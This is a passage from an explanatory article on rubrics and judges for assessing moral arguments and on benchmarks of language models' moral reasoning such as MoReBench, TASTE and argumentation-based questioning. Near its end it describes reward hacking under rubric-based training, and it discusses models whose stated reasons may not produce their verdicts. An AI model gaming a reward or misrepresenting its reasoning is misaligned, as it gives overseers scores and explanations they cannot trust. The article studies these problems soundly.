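| 8 | shows that the benefits outweigh the harm to other patients | No |

A judge who opposes assisted dying can still see whether an essay states its moral premise or cites evidence. To score line 6, the judge needs an opinion about which differences between patients matter, but not about the law. Lines 7 and 8 apply the criteria of acceptability and sufficiency to the disputed moral questions themselves.

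Leaving out lines 7 and 8 would make the rubric easier to apply, but an essay could then score full marks with a dreadful premise, such as that the lives of people who suffer have no value. Keeping them lets a judge fail every essay on the other side. As a compromise, judges could ask whether someone who had considered the main objections could reasonably accept the premise. Many opponents would say yes for the balancing principle and no for the premise that some lives have no value. This is still a moral judgment, but people who disagree about the law can more easily agree on it.

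A rubric can also be unfair when every line is neutral. This one has two lines about pressure on patients and none about a doctor's role, so a writer can ignore the second objection without losing marks. A useful check is to write the matching rubric for the other side, starting with "states the moral premise that links the danger to other patients to a ban", and see whether it is as strict.

### Choices in designing a rubric

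Line 1 is specific to this case. A general version, "states its main moral premise", would work for any essay. Specific lines leave less room for interpretation, and MoReBench, a test of language models' moral reasoning, uses them. But they have to be written for every question, and they can penalise a good argument that the rubric writer did not foresee. An essay writer who argued from a right to decide how one dies, and never mentioned suffering, would fail line 1 however clearly they stated their premise.

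Each line of a rubric should contain only one claim. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* describes a test whose reference answer was that deception and breaking promises are wrong. Some models stated this as two separate claims. The judge, also a model, compared each claim with the full reference answer, found no match and gave a score of zero.

The next choice is between pass-fail lines and graded ones. Pass-fail lines are simpler, but they give a barely adequate reply the same mark as an excellent one. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, used a scale from 0 to 1 to score critiques of arguments about ethics, politics, decision theory and AI. Their rubric defines particular marks. An overall mark of 0.5, for example, is for a critique that poses a significant problem and has no extremely obvious answer. They still found marks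 between about 0.2 and 0.8 hard to pin down, and sometimes could find no concrete reason why two people's marks differed.

Weights can change which essay wins. Suppose one essay passes lines 1, 2 and 5, and another passes lines 3 and 4. With one point per line, the first wins 3 to 2. If lines 3 and 4 count double because answering objections matters more, the second wins 4 to 3.

Adding up points also lets strengths compensate for weaknesses, whereas a cogent argument must meet all three criteria. Premises that are beyond dispute but irrelevant should not earn two-thirds of the marks. Cooper and colleagues avoid a similar problem by multiplying a critique's centrality (how much the position depends on the claims under attack) by its strength (how far it refutes those claims). The product estimates how much of the position the critique refutes, so a decisive attack on a trivial point scores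 close to zero.

A rubric that only rewards good points encourages people to include everything they can think of. Under Cooper and colleagues' rubric, a critique with one correct argument and nine wrong ones normally gets the same product as the correct argument alone, but the errors lose it marks on a separate line for correctness. Another line records "dead weight", material that contributes nothing to the argument. Because these penalties are separate, a reader can tell whether a low mark reflects a weak case or a strong one surrounded by errors.

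Judges can also give one overall mark. It can reflect merits not covered by the rubric, but a writer who gets 0.4 learns little from it. Cooper and colleagues ask judges for both an overall mark and a mark on each line. Judges start with the product as the overall mark, then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors.

### Correcting agreement for chance

If two judges often disagree when applying the same rubric, the rubric is unclear or at least one of them is often wrong. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts they mark the same, but this can be misleading.

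Suppose two judges mark 100 essays on line 4. Both pass 4 of them, both fail 84, and each passes 6 that the other fails. They agree on 88%, which sounds impressive. But each judge passed only ten essays. If both had picked their ten at random, they would have agreed on about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of the essays anyway, mostly by failing the same ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

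Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. If each judge had passed half the essays and they had still agreed on 88%, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.76.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The judges disagreed on 12% of the essays. If all 200 marks were paired at random, about 18% of the pairs would differ, so alpha is about 0.34. Alpha also works with more than two judges, with missing marks, and with graded scales, where it can treat marks of 1 and 3 as a worse disagreement than marks of 1 and 2.

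### An early attempt to score every dimension

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) brought the standards of informal logic into computer science. Its taxonomy divides argument quality into cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness, which roughly correspond to logic, persuasion and the conduct of a discussion. Cogency includes informal logic's three criteria, while the duty to answer objections falls under reasonableness as "global sufficiency".

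Three annotators scored 320 short texts from online debate sites on fifteen dimensions, using a scale from 1 to 3. The texts addressed questions such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. The table covers the 304 texts that all three considered argumentative. Alpha is for whichever two annotators agreed most, so it is a best-case figure.

| Dimension | What it means | Alpha | All three gave the same mark |
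|---|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** | The premises meet the three criteria | 0.44 | 40% |
| Local acceptability | The premises are worth believing | 0.46 | 27% |
| Local relevance | The premises bear on the conclusion | 0.47 | 33% |
| Local sufficiency | The premises give enough support | 0.44 | 37% |
| **Effectiveness** | The text persuades its audience | 0.45 | 42% |
| Credibility | The author comes across as trustworthy | 0.37 | 38% |
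| Emotional appeal | The text makes the audience more receptive | 0.26 | 43% |
| Clarity | The language is clear and to the point | 0.35 | 29% |
| Appropriateness | The style suits the issue | 0.36 | 17% |
| Arrangement | The parts come in the right order | 0.39 | 27% |
| **Reasonableness** | The text helps to resolve the issue | 0.50 | 41% |
| Global acceptability | The audience accepts these arguments as fair to raise | 0.44 | 32% |
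| Global relevance | The text helps people reach a conclusion | 0.42 | 22% |
| Global sufficiency | The text rebuts foreseeable objections | 0.27 | 45% |
| **Overall quality** | | 0.51 | 44% |

Global sufficiency shows why the correction for chance matters. The annotators gave identical marks more often on this dimension than on any other, yet its alpha is the second lowest. Few of the texts answered any objections, so most got a 1, and only one had a majority for the top mark. With marks this uneven, the annotators would often have agreed by chance.

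Wachsmuth and colleagues also report that at least two of the three annotators gave the same mark to between 87.5% and 98% of the texts, depending on the dimension. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because if three people chose at random from three marks, at least two would agree 78% of the time.

Judges agreed more on the criteria from informal logic than on most of the persuasive dimensions, but an alpha below 0.5 is too low to rely on one person's mark. Overall quality had the highest alpha, even though that mark reflects a subjective weighting of the other fourteen, as *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments (2020)* explains. Cogency and local sufficiency had a correlation of 0.84, so a rubric that adds them together comes close to counting the same judgment twice.

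Later researchers kept the taxonomy. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic (2020)* applied it to 5,285 arguments, and *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment (2025)* repeats its definitions. But rewording the definitions can change the standard. Wachsmuth and colleagues call a premise acceptable if it is "rationally worthy of being believed to be true", while a simplified version in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators? (2024)* requires only that the reasons *could* be true. The claim that relatives press half of all dying patients into asking for help could be true, so it meets the simplified standard even if there is no evidence for it.

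### Do people who share criteria agree?

According to Blair, graders who share criteria often agree on how to rank work. Agreeing on rankings is easier than agreeing on marks, because a grader who is always one point harsher than another will still rank the work in the same order. Wachsmuth and colleagues used alpha in a way that counts that harshness as disagreement, so their figures don't show whether Blair is right.

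Cooper and colleagues' data support him. Four to six people independently marked the critiques in a test set of 52, then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their differences. The researchers measured how often each person's original marks put two critiques of the same argument in the wrong order, judged by the group's final average, and gave mistakes more weight when the gap between the critiques was larger. People's error ranged from 0.007 to 0.024, compared with 0.068 for GPT-5, the best model they tested. The sample was small, and the final average included each person's own revised marks, which makes their error look smaller. They had also worked together on the project, so they shared more than a written rubric.

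In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test of whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. To build it, they asked ten safety researchers to use a shared rubric to score 135 proposals written by a model. Four researchers read each proposal. Different researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion did not generally improve agreement with the two researchers in the other pair, which was 49% afterwards. But agreement rose from 59% to 68% for judgments in which a researcher expressed strong confidence. It reached 83% when that researcher had also scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, though fewer than twenty pairs of proposals met both conditions.

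So sharing criteria is not enough to make people agree, even on rankings. Blair's claim holds up better when one piece of work is clearly superior and the graders know the subject well.

Baig and colleagues also analysed recordings of the discussions. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21% they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, or combined them differently. A rubric with fixed weights could remove some of these disagreements, but the researchers might still disagree about whether the weights were right.

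### Language models as judges

One argument in Cooper and colleagues' collection is meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human judges gave this critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 called it excellent and gave it 0.9. A better critique, which the human judges marked between 0.95 and 1, is that the moral claim is in the *second* premise, since it implies that Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks he ought to do.

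This was one of that model's worst mistakes. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had marked, Oesterheld's marks differed from Cooper's first marks by a weighted average of 0.139, and GPT-5's by 0.208. Models did little better when they reasoned at length before answering.

Judges have improved since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to 1,461 critiques. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is now the correlation between its overall marks and the experts' average marks, multiplied by 100. The researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85, because the experts' marks are noisy. In August 2026 the best models were still well below that, but the researchers loosely estimated that models would start to reach it in about a year. Uniform harshness does not affect a correlation, so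 a model could score highly even if all its marks were too low.

*TASTE* gave worse results on 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher had a confident and clear preference. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice 60% of the time at its highest effort setting and 48% at its lowest. Correcting for chance with the kappa formula gives 0.54 for the other researchers and 0.20 for the model at its highest setting. None of the other models did clearly better than guessing, and the lowest score was about 41%.

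With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated preference probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions in the rubric not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 points.

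A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score fifteen proposals, or six minutes each, so this is a fair complaint. The human preferences in the test record quick expert judgments, and a model that disagrees with them is not always wrong.

A model's strictness can also depend heavily on its instructions. In *SoundnessBench (2026)*, an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether research proposals were sound. With a standard prompt, it caught 5.4% of the proposals experts considered weak. A more aggressive prompt raised this to 55.6%, but the share of good proposals it recognised fell from 100% to 74.4%. Anyone using a model as a judge should therefore test the exact prompt on texts people have already marked.

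### Why agreement is not validity

A score is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose ten supporters of assisted dying mark two essays of equal quality, and all give 8 to the essay that favours it and 6 to the essay that opposes it. They agree perfectly, but the gap comes from their shared bias. Ten opponents might agree just as perfectly on the reverse scores.

Tests that compare models with experts have the same limitation. *IdeaTaste (2026)*, which measures how well models anticipate the research a scientific community later does, warns that a close match does not by itself imply higher quality. The community may have overlooked a better idea.

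A judge can also match the experts for the wrong reasons. Cooper and colleagues note that in their collection, the critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. A judge could therefore do well by recognising the writing style, and training other models to score well with that judge might improve only their style. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested for this. Training a model on the experts' marks mainly helped it identify low-quality critiques, many of them written by models. The trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one when the critiques were reworded, so style cannot explain all of the improvement.

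Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Cooper and colleagues report one somewhat reassuring case, in which people who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct largely agreed, after discussion, on how strong the critique was. But the researchers admit that their own intuitions influenced their marks when a critique relied on an imagined example, and that people's intuitions often match their conclusions.

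One of these examples concerned the claim that poverty does not make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. A critique compared somebody born without legs with somebody whose government had removed theirs at birth, and said it was odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Four judges gave the critique overall marks of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They all thought it was clear and addressed a central claim, so they disagreed mostly about whether the comparison was convincing. Many arguments about assisted dying rely on similar comparisons, such as the one between switching off a ventilator and prescribing a lethal drug.

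Language models may have the same bias if their training has made them favour some moral conclusions over others. Using several models as judges might not reveal it, because they may have learned from similar texts and human ratings.

To test whether judges' own conclusions affect their marks, the designer can write two essays that argue for opposite laws but match as closely as possible in structure, evidence and length, then have supporters and opponents mark both. If each group gives its own side two points more, the judges' conclusions are affecting the marks, and the line-by-line scores will show where. If the gap is all in lines 7 and 8, the designer can report those lines separately for each group. A gap in line 3 is more worrying, because judges should be able to recognise a fair description of an objection whichever side they are on. The same test works for a model, which can mark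 each essay many times. The test will not detect a bias that supporters and opponents share, such as a preference for fluent prose, so the designer should also have both groups mark a clumsy version of each essay that makes the same points.

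## Testing the moral reasoning of language models

Researchers can mark a language model's answer to a moral question by its verdict or by its argument. Marking the verdict is easier, because they can compare it with what most people say. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. Matching human judgments is not much use as a test on assisted dying, where people disagree. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, draw a comparison with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to sums, including their mistakes, would not be good at sums.

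Since 2025, researchers have tried two main ways of grading a model's argument. They check it against a list of points that a good answer should cover, or they question the model about it. The results apply only to the models tested, and developers have since released stronger ones.

### A checklist for every dilemma

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, for example about whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In others, an AI system has to decide what to do, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three people with a background in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, about 23 for each dilemma. A second expert reviewed each dilemma's criteria.

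Every criterion has a weight, from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critically harmful one. A response satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative criterion by avoiding it. Ignoring the minus signs,

score = 100 × (total weight of satisfied criteria) / (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose a terminally ill patient asks a doctor for help to die in a country that forbids it. A short checklist might give +3 for considering whether relatives have pressed the patient, +2 for considering better palliative care, +1 for mentioning the legal risk to the doctor, and −3 for advising the doctor to falsify records. A response that covers pressure and legal risk, and does not recommend falsifying records, scores 100 × (3 + 1 + 3) / 9, or about 78. An empty response scores about 33 because it does not recommend falsifying records. In MoReBench, negative criteria carry only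 about a tenth of the total weight, so an empty response would score about 10.

The language model GPT-oss-120b classified each response as meeting or not meeting each criterion. Two human experts also classified a sample of the responses, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75. GPT-oss-120b scored 76 against the experts' decisions on a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100. GPT-5 scored 77 and cost about eighty times as much.

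The table shows how fourteen models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did on the 500 test dilemmas.

| Dimension | What the response should do | Share of all criteria | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Find the relevant considerations and assumptions | 39% | 52.7% |
| Clear process | Set out systematic, well-supported reasoning | 13% | 53.6% |
| Logical process | Explain how the considerations bear on one another | 24% | 47.9% |
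| Helpful outcome | Clarify the possible actions and what they would lead to | 16% | 50.1% |
| Harmless outcome | Avoid illegal or harmful advice | 8% | 81.1% |

(The text of the paper gives some lower averages, such as 41.5% for logical process, but the fourteen scores in its own table average 47.9%.)

The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at anything else, perhaps partly because a response can avoid harm by leaving things out. They did worst at relating considerations to one another, the skill needed to weigh reasons. Larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones from the same company, and the scores were almost uncorrelated with scores on mathematics and coding tests. On a separate set of 150 dilemmas, the models were better at reasoning as Kantians or utilitarians than as virtue ethicists.

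A checklist could favour one side of a dilemma. To test for this, Chiu and colleagues had one group of experts write strong answers to 30 dilemmas, each for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group write strong answers for the opposite conclusions. The two groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this is a weak test, because even if every checklist favoured one side, each group would have argued for the favoured side in about half of the dilemmas, and their averages would still have been similar. A better test would measure the size of the gap between the two answers' scores on each dilemma.

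The experts' strong answers also scored far below the maximum of 1, so a low score does not show that a model reasons worse than a philosopher.

### Do the checklists underrate models?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think MoReBench makes models look worse than they are. Philosophers listed everything a good answer might include, while the models each wrote one answer. Someone who can think of thirty considerations may sensibly mention only ten.

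Zhu and Lazar therefore gave the philosophers' task to three frontier models from 2025 and early 2026, which wrote checklists for 100 of the dilemmas. A judge then checked whether each model's list included the point of each human criterion. Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 83.6% of the human content, GPT-5.4 88.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 89.0%. The models' ordinary answers to the same dilemmas had scored between 68 and 72.

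This is good evidence that the models can identify more relevant considerations than they mention in one answer. The exact figures are less convincing, because much weaker models did about as well. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 85.7% of the human content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored only 54. The judge may have been matching points loosely, since a long list of general considerations will contain something close to most specific ones. Having the judge compare each human checklist with a model's list for a different dilemma would test this. When Zhu and Lazar compared the wording of the checklists by computer, only 53.5% of the distinct human points had a close match, but that method can miss the same point in different words.

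In one dilemma, a music journalist has to decide whether to write an anniversary article about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Unlike GPT-5.4's checklist, the philosophers' included the points that somebody else may write the article if the journalist refuses, and that the rest of the band may be blameless. GPT-5.4's included the journalist's lifelong love of the band as a possible source of bias, and the advice to consult an editor, which the philosophers had left out.

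Across 100 dilemmas and eleven models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's checklist and 2,542 that appeared only in the human one. They had picked dilemmas where the human checklists seemed to have the most unique points, so the selection did not favor the models. But 2,559 of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not count as moral considerations. On consequences, harms and benefits, the counts were close, with 917 points only in the human checklists and 878 only in the models'.

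### What happened when models rewrote the criteria

Under MoReBench's instructions, criteria should reflect what most good responses would include, not just one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 of the human-written criteria against this rule and rewrite those that broke it, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The two models changed 44% of the criteria.

For example, one criterion had required a response to describe the bad precedent of habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version requires a response to address the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating. Zhu and Lazar then rescored the original answers from thirteen models. The table shows five of the models.

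| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |
| **Average of all thirteen** | **70.9** | **89.3** |

Zhu and Lazar are right that the original scores do not show that models are bad at moral reasoning. A thoughtful adviser could easily help the patient without mentioning precedents. RIET Lab reached a similar conclusion about its own small test, on which twelve frontier models scored low largely because of the task's framing and required format.

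The new scores do not show that models are good at moral reasoning either. Gemma 3 4B, which has only about four billion parameters and can run on a laptop, came within about a point of Claude Opus 4.6. The gap had been small under the original criteria too. The two models may reason about moral questions almost equally well, but it seems more likely that the checklist cannot detect the difference.

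The rewriting also seems to have made the changed criteria too easy. For five models that Zhu and Lazar examined closely, the share of points earned on these criteria rose from 52–59% to 94–97%. The same models earned 84–88% on criteria that had followed the rule all along. One would expect the two groups to be about equally hard if the rewriting had just brought the bad criteria up to the standard of the good ones.

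The figure of 44% depends on which rater applies the rule. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 marked 48% of the human criteria as breaking it, and Kimi K2.5 marked 30%. Those two and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on only 24%.

Specific criteria sometimes include the most insightful points. An important one is that somebody else may write the article, in which case refusing would achieve little. Under a general criterion such as "considers the consequences of refusing", a response that overlooked this would get the same credit as one that noticed it. A designer could give bonus credit for such points, so that a response gains from making them but does not fail for reasoning differently.

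None of this tests whether a response's conclusion follows from the considerations it lists. Zhu and Lazar say their rubric method cannot test this.

The scores also depend on which text the judge reads. The original MoReBench results were for thinking traces, the text a model produces before its answer. Companies often release only summaries of these traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces had the lowest score of all fourteen models for logical process, but its final answers had the highest overall score of the thirteen models that Zhu and Lazar compared. Its low score may therefore be due more to Google's summaries than to the model.

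### Noticing what matters

Writers of test dilemmas usually interpret the facts for the reader. If a dilemma states that a daughter has pressed her father to ask for help to die, the writer has already made the hardest judgment, which is whether she pressed him. A nurse on the ward might know only that the daughter visited on Tuesday, complained about the parking, and asked what another month of care would cost, and that her father first asked to die on Wednesday.

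Kilov and colleagues had six models from 2024 and early 2025 answer twelve published dilemmas. 590 people then compared the models' answers, in pairs, with one another and with answers from members of the public. Every model did at least as well as the public on all five skills the researchers asked about. The researchers then wrote twelve new stories that avoided morally loaded language and mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones. On these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were worse than the public at picking out what mattered morally. The estimate for Claude implies that people would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the public.

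The human answers had an advantage because the researchers had chosen the best of several for each story. The assessors also rated professional philosophers no higher than the public. Philosophers may be no better at everyday dilemmas, or untrained assessors may not notice what philosophers do better. Current models might do much better on the same stories. But the experiment shows that a model's results on tidy dilemmas may not carry over to untidy ones, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their own results do not rule this out.

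### Questioning a model about its own argument

A checklist settles in advance what a model should say. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, let the model choose its own argument and then test whether it can defend it. Their method has four phases:

1. The model gives a verdict on a dilemma in its own words. The researchers separate the reasoning it produced before the verdict from the justification it presents to the reader.
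2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main argumentation scheme in each of these texts, usually from a list of thirteen, and adapts the scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions, once in defence of its reasoning and once in defence of its justification.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately score each answer for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, and then score the defence as a whole on versions of the same three criteria.

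Suppose a model concludes that the law should permit assisted dying because compassion requires relieving patients' pain. The judge would probably classify this as value-based practical reasoning and ask whether sedation would also relieve the pain. Praising compassion again would be a poor answer, and a better one would explain that some patients want to remain conscious for as long as they live. If the model had argued from an established rule instead, the judge would have asked different questions, so the method does not require a model to reason from any particular moral theory.

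The researchers tested nine models on 200 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, a collection published in 2023. A defence could score "not met", "partially met" or "fully met" on each criterion, and it failed if it scored "not met" on any.

| Model | Defences that failed | Defences the judges disagreed about | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.5% | – |
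| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 1.3% | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 2.8% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 3.3% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 4.3% | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large | 12.8% | 4.5% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 30.3% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 29.0% | 62.5% |

(The last column has no figure for GPT-5.4 because OpenAI encrypts its reasoning.)

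Every model failed the relevance criterion, which requires addressing the question, less than 0.5% of the time. Most failures were of sufficiency, meaning that the model did not give enough support for its conclusion. Judged as a whole, Claude's defences failed sufficiency 51.1% of the time. Llama's individual answers failed it in 46.9% of defences, but this result is partly an artefact, because Llama often did not follow the required format and the judges then scored the wrong piece of text.

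### How far the judges agreed

The two judges agreed about whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, but that figure needs correcting for chance. Overall, 18.2% of defences failed. If we assume that each judge failed that share, chance agreement is 0.182² + 0.818², or about 0.70, and

κ = (0.896 − 0.702) / (1 − 0.702) ≈ 0.65

This agreement is respectable but uneven. Claude and Llama account for about two-thirds of the failures, and kappa calculated separately for each of them is only about 0.4. The judges readily agreed that the other models' defences were adequate, but agreed much less about the defences that were in serious doubt. People settled these disagreements by reading the defences, so the final results do not rest on the model judges' verdicts alone.

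The two judges, Claude and GPT-5.4, were also test subjects, and one finished first and the other last. Neither seems to have favoured itself much. GPT-5.4 judged Claude's defences insufficient about as often as Claude did, and the two hardly ever disagreed about GPT-5.4's defences. Judges from companies with no model in the test would still be better, especially as Claude also wrote the questions for all the models.

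### Is hedging a fault?

Henselmans and colleagues found that words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could" made up about 1.3% of the text in defences with low marks for sufficiency, compared with 0.9% in those with high marks. Both groups had a similar median length of about 750 words. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their argument in only 2.1% of defences. More often, they answered a hard question by making their original claim weaker or more conditional.

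Narrowing a claim can be the kind of evasion that Walton and Krabbe warned about, but it can also be the right response to a good question. The supporter of assisted dying who promised to vote against the bill if investigators had found fifty cases of pressure, rather than five, made a conditional claim. The condition improved the argument, but a judge using this rubric might have marked it down for narrowing the original claim.

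The researchers acknowledge that their rubric cannot distinguish a justified qualification from an evasive one. This makes Claude's failure rate hard to interpret. Phrases such as "I think" and "unclear" appeared in 34.8% of its defences, compared with 17.4% of the other models'. Claude may have been avoiding commitment, or it may have been more honest about dilemmas the researchers had chosen for their ambiguity.

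Henselmans and colleagues suggest giving the model a role in a situation where the people affected by its decision can accept or reject its concessions. This would be more realistic, but people might accept a concession merely because it pleased them, so an evaluator would still have to judge whether the model had a good reason to make it.

### Reasoning and justification

Henselmans and colleagues found that a model's justification was harder to defend than the reasoning before it, even though the model writes the justification for a reader. This held for all eight models whose reasoning they could score. The difference was small, at most about 0.04 on any criterion on a scale from 0 to 1. It may also be due to the set-up, because a model defending its reasoning was given both texts, while one defending its justification was given only that.

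For every model, the reasoning and the justification used different schemes in at least 20% of dilemmas. Some of these differences may be labelling errors, because trained people often disagree about schemes. To find out how many, we would need to know how often Claude gives two different labels to the same text.

Labelling errors are a less likely explanation for the direction of the change. Argument from consequences was the main scheme in about 8% of the reasoning texts and 16% of the justifications, while value-based practical reasoning was less common in the justifications. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar shift in trolley problems, in which somebody must choose who will be killed. Models appealed more to duties and rules while reasoning, and more to consequences when explaining their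 choice afterwards. Someone who reads only the explanations could therefore think that consequences weigh more in a model's choices than its reasoning suggests.

### Did the reasons produce the verdict?

Even a perfect defence would not show that a model reached its verdict for the reasons it gave. The same is true of people. An employer who rejects an applicant out of prejudice may later give a cogent argument about qualifications.

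In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving those answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." Haas and colleagues call one obstacle to testing competence the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

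Henselmans and colleagues think that an imitation of moral reasoning should fail when somebody questions its individual steps. Because the models mostly handled such questions, the researchers conclude that the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis is false for these dilemmas. This seems too quick, because people have answered standard critical questions like these in print for centuries, and a model could have learned to imitate the answers as well as the arguments. The researchers also report that the same models failed tests of coherence in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), a companion study of moral decisions that models made as agents, so a model that can defend a verdict evidently may not be able to stick to it.

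A more direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *RFEval* (2026) inserts contrary reasoning into a model's output and lets the model continue. It counts the model's reasoning as faithful only if the reasoning is consistent with the answer and influences it. Suppose a model says it supports assisted dying because interviews detect pressure from relatives. If researchers insert the claim that interviews miss most cases, and the model gives the same verdict without explaining why, its verdict probably didn't depend on the interviews.

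Researchers can also change the dilemma. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues want tests that vary both morally relevant and morally irrelevant details. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, while the day of the week makes no difference. They also want tests to vary the format, because models have given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Andrew Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

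*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids relying on a model as judge by using changes that should not matter. To rely on a judge, we would first have to know that it was itself sensitive to moral considerations. Otherwise, as the paper puts it, we would be letting students "mark each other's homework". But a model that gave the same answer to everything would pass a test with only irrelevant changes, so the test also needs relevant ones.

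Nearly everyone can agree that a model's verdict on a case of assisted dying should depend on whether the patient is competent and not on the colour of the ward. But people disagree about whether it matters if a doctor prescribes a lethal drug instead of switching off a ventilator, so researchers who swap one for the other cannot mark a model wrong merely for changing its verdict or for keeping it. They can check whether it treats the difference the same way in other cases, and whether it can explain why.

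## What happens when models are trained to satisfy a rubric

Developers can use a rubric to train a model as well as to test it. The model then learns to write whatever earns marks, which may not be a better argument.

In this kind of training, the model answers a question, a judge (usually another model) decides which criteria the answer meets, and a program adds up their weights to give a reward. In one common method, the model writes several answers to each question, and the program compares their rewards:

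advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes four essays on assisted dying, with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantage is about 1.4 for the best essay, about −1.4 for the worst and 0 for the other two.

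This calculation does not depend on why the best essay got its marks, so the model will do more of whatever earned them, whether that was answering the objection about pressure or using more headings.

A measure can work well until somebody tries to score better on it. For example, a hospital paid for having few patients in its emergency department might move them to a corridor. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the standard definition of reward hacking, which is that raising an imperfect reward makes the model worse at what the reward was meant to measure.

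### When the marks rise and the answers get worse

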